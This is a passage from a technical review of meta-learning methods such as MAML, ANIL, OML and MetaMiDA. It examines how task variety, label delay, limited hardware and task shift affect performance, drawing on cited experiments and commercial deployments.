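Raising v from 1 to 4 makes the pre-training tasks more varied, but the best starting weight is still 0, so the expected loss on later tasks with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 remains 1.8. The loss would fall only if most of the added tasks were on the same side of 0 as the later ones.

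Variety can do more for the features. If some of the added tasks need the input x₂, training favors a body that passes it on, which helps with any later task that depends on x₂. But an engineer who doesn't know about x₂ would include such tasks only by luck.

### A test on earthquake recordings

*Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* varied both the choice of pre-training tasks and their distance from the test tasks. In each task, a network had to decide whether a five-second recording contained an earthquake signal or only noise. The signals came from a simulator with five settings, such as the shape of the signal and the number of layers in the ground. Three levels of each setting gave 3⁵ = 243 tasks. Each task had 210 recordings with a simulated signal in much stronger real noise, and 210 with noise alone.

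The researchers trained a separate network on each task and grouped the tasks by how similar the networks' features were. To make the test tasks differ from the pre-training tasks, they held out one group of 102 tasks for testing and pre-trained on the other 141. A second test used 35 tasks made from real earthquake recordings.

They compared Reptile and first-order MAML with ordinary pre-training. The four networks had between 389 and 274,017 weights, and pre-training used between 10 and 100 recordings of each class per task. Each network then learned a new task from 1, 5, 10 or 50 recordings of each class, in up to 20 steps.

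Meta-learning usually did better than ordinary pre-training on the real recordings, and it tended to be ahead during the first five steps. On the simulated test tasks, which were more like the pre-training tasks, which method did better depended on the network and the amount of data. With large networks and plenty of examples, the methods performed about equally well.

These comparisons used each method's best accuracy at any point during the 20 steps. This favours methods whose accuracy peaks and then falls, as happened with ordinary pre-training in one setting with a single example per class. A deployed system would have no spare labelled data for deciding when to stop, so the practical advantage of meta-learning may be larger than reported.

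On the real recordings, both kinds of pre-training beat training from scratch when pre-training used at most 20 recordings of each class per task and the new task supplied at least five. When pre-training used much more data, training from scratch did better. The researchers attribute this to the pre-trained networks becoming "dug-in", but whenever their design increased the pre-training data, it also gave the network trained from scratch more data from the new task. At the top of the range, that network learned from 150 recordings of each class, while the pre-trained networks had at most 50. Those extra examples may explain some of the reversal. Training from scratch on that much data is also impossible when a new task has only a few labelled examples.

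The test of variety changed how often each pre-training task appeared but kept the same pool of tasks. Uniform sampling drew every task equally often, so large groups of similar tasks dominated. The alternative arranged the tasks in a family tree and gave each one a sampling weight of 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of branchings between the root and the task. A task two branchings from the root appeared 16 times as often as one six branchings away.

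This more diverse sampling lowered accuracy on the simulated test tasks, where it had favoured pre-training tasks less like the test tasks, and raised accuracy on the real recordings, where it had favoured tasks more like them. This is direct evidence that similarity to the later tasks matters more than variety. But it comes from two test sets and one network size, and the researchers did not add any new tasks, so a much broader pool might still have helped on both test sets.

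Similarity is also hard to judge in advance. The real recordings were moderately similar to the simulated ones by the researchers' measure, but the networks took longer to reach their best accuracy on the real ones.

### MetaMiDA

Broader tasks are not the only possible repair. Zhang, Li and Giannakis (2025), in *Learnable Loss Geometries with Mirror Descent for Scalable and Convergent Meta-Learning*, kept the pre-training narrow and meta-learned part of the update rule along with the starting point. Their method, MetaMiDA, does not update the network's weights directly. It updates a second set of numbers, z, and a learned function g converts them into weights:

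z ← z − α ∇L(θ′; S), where θ′ = g(z)

If g leaves z unchanged, this is MAML's inner step. If the slope of g varies, the same change in z moves the weights further where g is steep than where it is flat, so the outer loop can learn where large steps are safe.

Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer network on miniImageNet and tested it on other datasets. The figures are accuracy in per cent on 5-way 5-shot tasks:

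| New tasks | MAML | ANIL | BOIL | MetaMiDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tieredImageNet | 65.8 | 66.5 | 69.4 | 72.5 |
| CUB | 53.1 | 55.8 | 60.9 | 64.7 |
| Cars | 44.6 | 46.6 | 50.6 | 54.2 |

MetaMiDA beat all three methods on every dataset without more varied pre-training tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that what it learns about the loss depends partly on the network's architecture, which stays the same when the images change. But it already led MAML by about 9 points on miniImageNet itself, compared with 7 on tieredImageNet, 12 on birds and 10 on cars. MetaMiDA therefore seems to be better at learning tasks in general, rather than especially resistant to task shift.

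The comparison also favours MetaMiDA in the number of inner steps. MetaMiDA took ten at test time, whereas the other three methods' scores on birds and cars match those published by Oh and colleagues, whose networks took one. This cross-dataset test had no baseline with ordinary pre-training. In a 2019 experiment by Chen and colleagues, ordinary pre-training reached 65.6% on the same transfer from miniImageNet to birds, though with a much larger network.

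### Small language models

Varied tasks are easy to make from text. In *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining*, Africa, Weiss and colleagues (2025) built few-shot tasks from unlabelled English text by choosing 32 words, hiding them in sentences and asking the model which of the 32 was missing. Each task had four support sentences per word. Pre-training alternated between ordinary next-token prediction and these tasks, which used first-order MAML. The inner loop updated only a small output network, much as in ANIL.

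They trained four models, with 11 million to 570 million parameters, and then fine-tuned them for named-entity recognition (marking the names of people, organisations and places), which is a different kind of task from guessing a hidden word. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of all names that the model finds.

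In languages with their own fine-tuning data, MAML raised the largest model's F1 relative to ordinary pre-training by 6.2% when only the output layer was trained and by 4.8% when the whole model was trained. It lowered the smallest model's F1 by 8.3% and 3.0% in the same two settings.

A harder test used Tagalog and Cebuano, for which the models received no fine-tuning examples. When fine-tuning changed only the output layer, MAML raised the F1 of the 65-million-parameter model from 0.09 to 0.22 and that of the largest by 0.03. When fine-tuning changed the whole model, the 65-million-parameter model gained only 0.026, the next size up gained nothing, and the largest lost 0.034. (The paper's summary table gives this last result as a gain of 8.1%, but the detailed table gives a loss of 8.0%, which agrees with the text.) MAML evidently helped most when fine-tuning could change little of the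 network.

Practising these tasks with MAML also worsened perplexity on general text in three of the four models after the same number of training steps. In the largest model, perplexity rose from 49.9 without MAML to 66.6 with it. But Diehl Martinez, Africa and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Research*, report that MAML improved perplexity by 4–15%. The two papers come from the same group, and their figures are hard to reconcile. Miranda and colleagues found no significant difference between training GPT-2, an older language model, with MAML and training it in the ordinary way.

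Africa and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance could account for some of the smaller gains. Their ordinary models never saw the hidden-word tasks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of MAML from that of the tasks. Unlike TTT-E2E, the models also did not learn from a stream.

### Invented labelling rules and distortions

Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, go further and invent tasks for the kinds of change they expect in a stream. Their model, Latent Concept PFN, then keeps its weights fixed. Its first part, an encoder, turns each image into 16 numbers. The second part, TabPFN, is a network that other researchers trained on a huge number of artificial datasets. It uses the numbers for a set of labelled examples to predict the label of a new one. To learn a new class, the model stores a few labelled examples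 and uses them whenever it makes a prediction.

Only the encoder learns during pre-training. For the experiments with digits, Narayanan and colleagues trained it on handwritten letters and described each letter by seven attributes, such as whether it has a loop or a vertical stroke. They mixed three kinds of practice task:

- Invented rules (about 42% of tasks): a random function assigns labels based on the attributes and, in most cases, also on the pixels. The same letter can belong to class 1 in one task and class 3 in the next.
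- Distorted images (40%): the labels stay the same, but up to five random distortions bend the images. In 30% of these tasks, the program leaves one distortion out of the support set, so the model first meets it in the query set.
- Ordinary tasks (about 18%): the model tells undistorted letters apart.

The invented rules address the problem behind OSAKA's font task. If any attribute might determine the next label, the encoder has to keep them all. The 26 letters have 20 distinct combinations of attributes, which can be divided into two classes in about a million ways. The labels of such tasks conflict, so ordinary pre-training could not simply merge them. This variety therefore gives meta-learning an advantage that more photographs of more classes would not.

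Narayanan and colleagues tested the frozen model on three streams. In one, handwritten digits appeared at five angles, from upright to a rotation of 60°. Another was Split-MNIST. The third used chest X-rays from four hospitals and asked whether the patient had tuberculosis. For the X-rays, they pre-trained a separate model on medical images, with 12 findings such as an enlarged heart as its attributes. The table gives final accuracy in per cent:

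| Method | Weights change in the stream | Rotated digits | Split-MNIST | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Concept PFN | no | 78.9 | 79.4 | 74.9 |
| TabPFN with ImageNet features | no | 78.5 | 63.8 | 66.8 |
| DER++ | yes | 91.8 | 74.9 | 77.7 |
| InfLoRA | yes | 95.8 | 71.4 | 81.4 |

DER++ replays stored examples while it trains. InfLoRA adds small trainable modules to a large pre-trained network and keeps new updates from interfering with old ones. Both trained on all the data at each stage of the stream. The frozen model stored only 16 images per class at each stage for the X-rays and five for the digits, yet it led on Split-MNIST.

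The model also forgot little. On Split-MNIST, its accuracy on earlier digits fell by 7.2 points, compared with 27.3 for DER++. Narayanan and colleagues write that the model forgot least in every setting, but in their results InfLoRA forgot slightly less on both Split-MNIST and the X-rays.

A model with frozen weights can still forget, because new examples can change how it classifies digits it learned earlier. In one run, accuracy on the digits 2 and 3 fell from 80% to 56% when 6 and 7 were added. The model had begun to label many 2s as 7s. Its estimates of the strokes had hardly changed, but the stored 7s had nearly the same attributes as those 2s.

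### Planning for a shift

The method requires pre-training data that share the stream's input format and attributes. Letters and digits meet this condition because both consist of strokes. The X-ray stream is even closer to its pre-training data, which included tuberculosis as a diagnosis and other images from two of the four hospitals. None of the three streams tests what happens when a new class depends on something outside the list of attributes and unlike anything in the practice tasks.

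Inventing the right practice tasks widens the training distribution until it includes the later tasks, so by the usual definition those tasks are no longer out-of-distribution. This distinction matters to the robot's engineers, who have to decide in the factory which changes to include in the practice tasks, but it hardly matters to the family if the robot sorts the laundry correctly.

Defenders can fairly reply that such planning requires only a rough idea of the later tasks. Narayanan and colleagues used no digits in pre-training, and a random rule is not chosen to match any particular rule in the stream. The distortions they used in pre-training moved the pixels, on average, by no more than half their average distance from the centre of the image, whereas a 60° rotation moves them by the full distance. The model therefore handled a larger change than those in pre-training, although it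 had stored labelled examples at every angle.

A stricter measure is accuracy on each new angle before the model has stored any examples of it. Latent Concept PFN scored 56.8 points above random guessing, while TabPFN with ImageNet features, which had not been trained on distorted letters, scored 55.3. Training on distortions brought little visible benefit on the rotations it was meant to prepare the model for. The gap was larger on X-rays from a hospital not yet seen in the stream, where Latent Concept PFN scored 14.6 points above guessing and TabPFN scored 8.0. The two models also differ in their features and in their use of attributes, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the invented tasks.

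A better test would leave an entire kind of change out of pre-training. Engineers could pre-train one model on invented rules alone and test it on distorted images, then do the reverse. They could also test combined changes, since no practice task paired an invented rule with a distortion, and no stream introduced new classes and a new kind of image together. A stream of new digits at new angles would show whether the model can handle two familiar changes that it hasn't seen together.

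If the engineers' list is too short, a frozen model can't update its encoder to compensate. For example, if the encoder ignores name tags, the robot can store every shirt in the house without learning to sort them by owner.

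## What the assumptions cost in deployed systems

Experiments usually give a model practice tasks like the later ones, a correct label soon after each prediction, some signal when the task changes, and enough memory and time to learn. A household robot may have none of these. How much each missing condition hurts performance depends on how the robot uses its meta-learned weights. It can restart from the same fixed weights for every task, freeze the lower layers and keep training the top ones, as in OML, or keep updating the starting weights.

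### Practice tasks that resemble the later ones

Unfamiliar tasks reduce performance most in a robot that always restarts from the same weights, because it never gets better at learning them. If the network's lower layers are frozen, the top layers can still learn from more examples over time, but the robot can gain missing features only by updating its starting weights, and it performs badly until those updates take effect.

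*Efficient Continual Adaptation of Pretrained Robotic Policy with Online Meta-Learned Adapters* adapts a pre-trained robot-arm controller to a series of new tasks. The controller has 16.5 million weights and works from a written instruction, camera images and the positions of the arm's joints. The researchers pre-trained it on five tasks, froze it, and then trained an adapter, a small module of 230,000 extra weights, for each later task. The standard method, LoRA, starts every adapter from scratch. The paper's method, OMLA, meta-learns the adapter's starting weights from recorded demonstrations of all earlier tasks. The inner loop takes a step on a few moments from one demonstration, and the outer loop measures the loss on a similar-looking moment from another. The adapter then trains on 20 demonstrations of the new task.

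The table gives the average success rate over five new tasks, in per cent. The first three rows come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, and the last from a real robot arm:

| New tasks differ in | OMLA | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86 | 71 |
| Layout of the scene | 69 | 57 |
| Goals, such as opening a drawer | 58 | 52 |
| Blocks to pick up (real arm) | 84 | 60 |

On the object tasks, the researchers also stopped adding data from new tasks during deployment, so OMLA could meta-learn only from the original five. Success fell six points, from 86% to 80%. The paper reports this as a 7.5% drop because it divides the difference by the lower figure; relative to 86%, the drop is 7%. The 14.6% drop with dissimilar pre-training tasks is also relative to the lower figure; success fell 11 points, from 86% to 75%. OMLA still beat LoRA in both cases.

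It is less clear that meta-learning produced the gain. Unlike LoRA's adapters, OMLA's learn from earlier demonstrations, and no adapter was trained on those demonstrations without meta-learning as a control.

### Prompt and correct labels

In OSAKA, the model receives the labels right after each prediction, but a family might correct the robot's sorting only at the weekend. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of late labels on a network that had to predict where each photograph in a stream was taken. Accuracy was 20.2% with immediate labels, 15.8% when they came 10 steps late and 11.7% when they came 100 steps late. Extra updates per step recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Twelve methods that also learned from the newest, unlabelled photographs did no better than plain training on the late labels with the same computing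 budget. Replaying stored, labelled photographs that resembled the newest ones did help.

Those networks used replay, not MAML or ANIL. A system that restarts for every batch, as MAML and ANIL do on OSAKA, should be more sensitive to delay because it fits only the latest labelled batch. That batch is useful only if the task has not changed since. If a task continues with probability α at each step and labels arrive d steps late, the chance that the task is unchanged is α^(d+1), ignoring tasks that return in the meantime. When tasks last 50 steps on average, this chance falls from 98% without delay to 80% with a delay of 10 steps and 36% with a delay of 50. When tasks average 10 steps, a delay of 10 reduces it to 31%.

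Late labels do less harm to a model with a frozen body and top layers that keep learning. A label for a new mug is still useful a week later, as long as its meaning hasn't changed. Late labels can also improve starting weights that are still being trained, but methods such as Continual-MAML detect a change of task from a jump in the loss, so they can't detect the change until the labels arrive.

How long a wrong label does damage depends on what the system keeps between tasks. If one label in ten is wrong, a 5-way 1-shot task has a 41% chance of including at least one wrong label, and that task will probably go badly. A system that returns to its starting weights after each task then discards the error. In OML, the error stays in the top layers until later examples correct it. If the system keeps updating its starting weights, the error can affect every later task, and a run of wrong labels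 could look like a change of task.

### Knowing when the task has changed

A robot that resets to fixed starting weights for each new task needs a signal that the task has changed. Without one, it either resets too often and wastes data, or carries on and risks applying the old task's rule to the new task. OML doesn't need this signal, but each of its outputs must keep the same meaning. If a family switches the robot from sorting clothes by fabric to sorting them by owner, the new labels overwrite the old ones.

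OMLA forgets nothing in the LIBERO tests because it keeps a separate adapter for each task. This works only if the robot can select the right adapter. LIBERO's written instructions identify the task, but an instruction like "put the shirts away" doesn't specify which rule the family has in mind.

A system that recognises a returning task may be able to recover much of what it seems to have forgotten. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) trained networks on sequences of 5 to 20 image tasks and saved a copy after each task. They tested every copy on all the tasks, after 10 gradient steps on up to 10 examples of the task being tested. A network trained by plain gradient descent often scored close to chance on earlier tasks when given no examples, but with five it recovered most of its former accuracy and came close to methods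 that had replayed stored examples throughout training. Accuracy rose much more on old tasks than on tasks the network had not yet learned, so the network must have retained something specific to the old ones.

Final accuracy can make forgetting look more permanent than it is, because it tests a model without any reminder. But the tests that did give a reminder supplied correctly labelled examples of the right task. The robot would have to recognise that an old task had returned, then either ask its owner for labels or use stored examples. The number of examples needed is also uncertain. The paper gives it as a total per task in one place and as a number per class in another, so a task with ten classes could need either 5 labels or 50.

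### Memory and time for updates

Data may also arrive faster than a model can learn from it. In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) used the same collection of photographs as Csaba and colleagues, but kept sending new data while the model was still training. A simple baseline beat every continual learning method they considered. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) allowed a fixed amount of computation per step, and standard methods for reducing forgetting also performed poorly under that limit.

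*MetaCLBench* measured the costs of meta-continual learning on three small computers: a Jetson Nano with 4 GB of memory, a Raspberry Pi 3B+ with 1 GB and a Raspberry Pi Zero 2 with 512 MB. The operating system and background services take more than half of that on the Nano and the Zero 2, and about 40% on the Pi 3B+. The six methods were:

- OML and ANML.
- OML+AIM and ANML+AIM, which add a module that selects which parts of the network should handle each example.
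- LifeLearner, which adds replay of compressed features to ANML, and Latent OML, which adds LifeLearner's replay to OML.

The streams contained new classes from two image datasets and three sound datasets, with up to 30 examples per class. The table gives accuracy in per cent for small convolutional networks. "All at once" is a reference network that trained on all the new classes together, in several passes:

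| Dataset | New classes | Ordinary pre-training | ANML | ANML+AIM | OML+AIM | LifeLearner | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 30 | 26.0 | 27.2 | 34.6 | 31.1 | 45.2 | 44.5 |
| miniImageNet | 20 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 |
| Spoken commands | 10 | 21.3 | 42.9 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| City sounds | 5 | 18.2 | 59.6 | 43.9 | 38.5 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| Everyday sounds (ESC-50) | 20 | 19.6 | 30.8 | 23.3 | 18.1 | 38.1 | 43.5 |

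In these tests, ANML had ordinary pre-training before its meta-training, and it beat ordinary pre-training alone on all five datasets, by 1 to 41 points. Replay added another 5 to 28 points in LifeLearner. All of these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried ten learning rates for each method on the new classes and reported the best result, while a deployed device gets only one attempt.

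Costs differed even more than accuracy. These are the figures for learning 900 CIFAR-100 images on the Raspberry Pi 3B+:

| Method | Peak memory, MB | Time, minutes | Energy, kJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANML | 40 | 5 | 1.4 |
| LifeLearner | 15 | 6 | 1.7 |
| OML+AIM | 834 | 25 | 6.8 |
| ANML+AIM | 1,093 | 107 | 29.4 |
| ANML, whole network learns | 100 | 190 | 52.5 |
| All at once | 40 | 31 | 8.6 |

On ESC-50, the two AIM methods and the version of ANML that updates its whole network ran out of memory on this device.

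The whole-network version of ANML, which lets the body learn, raised accuracy on miniImageNet from 32.7% to 42.9%, but it took more than two days to learn 600 images, compared with 19 minutes. On spoken commands it took ten times as long and lowered accuracy to 13.5%. *MetaCLBench* did not include Continual-MAML or similar methods, but updating the starting weights of a whole network on such a device would probably take at least as long, since the outer loop adds to the ordinary updates.

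For each dataset, the researchers used some classes for meta-training and the rest for the stream, so none of the tests crossed domains. The benchmark is still a good guide to memory, time and energy, which depend little on whether the images resemble those used in meta-training. But accuracy could be much lower in a home where the input differs from the meta-training data.

### Practising on upcoming tasks

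If poorly matched practice tasks are the problem, one remedy is to practise on the upcoming tasks. Inamdar and colleagues tried this. Before each new task, they made a MAML update on five labelled examples per class from each of the next three tasks (only the next one on Split-MNIST), then trained on the new task as usual.

They then measured how well the networks learned tasks beyond those three from five examples. Accuracy improved for most of the continual learning methods they tested. In some cases it also improved on earlier tasks, which the procedure was not designed to do. On a stream of rotated digits, MAML did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same advance examples, so the benefit there did not come only from the additional data. The exception was a version of CIFAR-100 in which each task covered a separate group of related classes. These tasks had little in common, and practising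 on the next three tended to make the networks worse at learning the ones after that.

A deployed system can seldom see examples from later tasks in advance. Inamdar and colleagues obtained them by delaying the model's training until the next three tasks had already arrived. In a home, the robot would have to collect labels for mugs, laundry and groceries before it started to learn about mugs, so it would always be three tasks behind. The family may not know what it will want next month, let alone have labelled examples of it. The method is more realistic when changes are planned, such as when a shop photographs its new products before they go on sale.

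### Documented deployments

Companies use methods from the MAML family, mostly for advertising and recommendations. *Learning to Expand Audience via Meta Hybrid Experts and Critics* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that finds audiences for campaigns on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. Each campaign is a task, and the marketer supplies a list of suitable users to learn from. The same user can suit one campaign but not another, so the labels conflict across tasks, which favours meta-learning. The system runs 400 to 500 campaigns a day. It updates its general model daily with MAML, fits a model to each new campaign in about five minutes and then updates that model every hour.

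In a week-long trial, the share of users who responded as the campaign intended rose by 4.6% for articles, 7.9% for videos and 15.4% for advertisements. These gains may not all come from meta-learning, because the system being replaced apparently trained a separate model from scratch for each campaign (though one passage of the paper describes it as pre-trained). An offline test shows meta-learning's contribution more clearly, and in that test pre-training of some kind mattered far more than the choice of MAML. The test measured the probability that a model ranks a random suitable user above a random unsuitable one. For small campaigns, this was 0.593 for a simple network without pre-training and 0.712 for the same network with ordinary pre-training. The full WeChat model scored 0.717 with ordinary training and 0.724 with MAML.

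*Federated Reconstruction* (Singhal, Sidahmed and colleagues, 2021) reports a deployment in a phone keyboard that suggests stickers and animated images. Each phone receives shared weights, keeps them fixed and fits a small set of personal weights to its owner's past choices, a split much like ANIL's. First-order meta-learning trains the shared weights for this purpose. Clicks on suggestions rose by 29.3% over an earlier system that the paper does not identify. In a separate test on film ratings, the method predicted new users' ratings with 43.3% accuracy, compared with 40.8% when the shared weights came from ordinary training.

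Two other deployments provide less evidence about MAML itself:

- Alipay, a payment app, has used a training system for MAML-type models since early 2022. Xiao, Huan and colleagues (2024), in *G-Meta*, report that it cut the time needed to deliver a new advertising model from 3.7 to 1.2 hours. Sales per click also improved, but they attribute this to more training data and tasks.
- The delivery platform Meituan-Keeta predicts delivery times with a different kind of meta-learning, in which one network generates weights for another. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *UME*, prepared it for newly launched cities by training part of the model without the historical statistics that a new city lacks.

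These companies have advantages that the robot lacks. Users' clicks and completed deliveries label the data automatically, data centres can do the heavy training, and a new campaign or city belongs to the same business as the old ones. No published account appears to describe OML, ANML or Continual-MAML in a commercial product, or a MAML-based product that copes with a large task shift. *MetaClaw* (2026), which applies continual meta-learning to language-model agents "in the wild", tested the agents on tasks written to simulate deployment, not on sessions with real users.

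### Fixed weights, updated weights or periodic retraining

Fixed starting weights take the least compute and are the easiest to test before release. They make sense if the network's body already has the features that later tasks need, or if tasks change too quickly for updates to help. Updating the starting weights on the device makes sense if tasks need new features and last a long time, labels arrive promptly, and the hardware can handle the computation, which a Raspberry Pi probably can't.

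Periodic retraining moves training to the developer's own computers. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a cycle in which a robot logs its successes, failures and human takeovers. Developers use the log to find gaps, collect data to fill them, retrain the model offline and release it only after it passes validation. They can also correct labels and mix old tasks with new ones to limit forgetting. *How to Retrain Recommender System?* (2020) uses meta-learning for the retraining step, with a network that turns the old model and the latest data into a new model intended to do well in the next period.

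Retraining the model takes longer than learning on the device, and it may reduce privacy because logs may have to leave the home. As an invented example, suppose a new laundry rule reduces the robot's accuracy to 40%. Learning on the device raises it to 65% after a day, and a retrained model raises it to 80% after a week. If the rule lasts ten weeks, accuracy averages 76% with retraining alone and 65% with learning on the device alone. If the rule lasts five days, the retrained model arrives too late, so accuracy averages 40% with retraining alone and 60% with learning on the device. Doing both would average 78% over ten weeks and 60% over five days.

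WeChat's system combines the two in much this way, training the general model daily and making hourly updates for each campaign. A similar design for the robot would let only the top layers learn at home and replace the lower layers with each release. The old top layers would no longer match the new features, so the robot would have to keep some labelled examples of every task and retrain the top layers on them after each release. The developer would also need recordings from real homes, with their late and missing labels, to find out whether the new version is better, because accuracy on the pre-training classes is a poor guide to performance on a stream.
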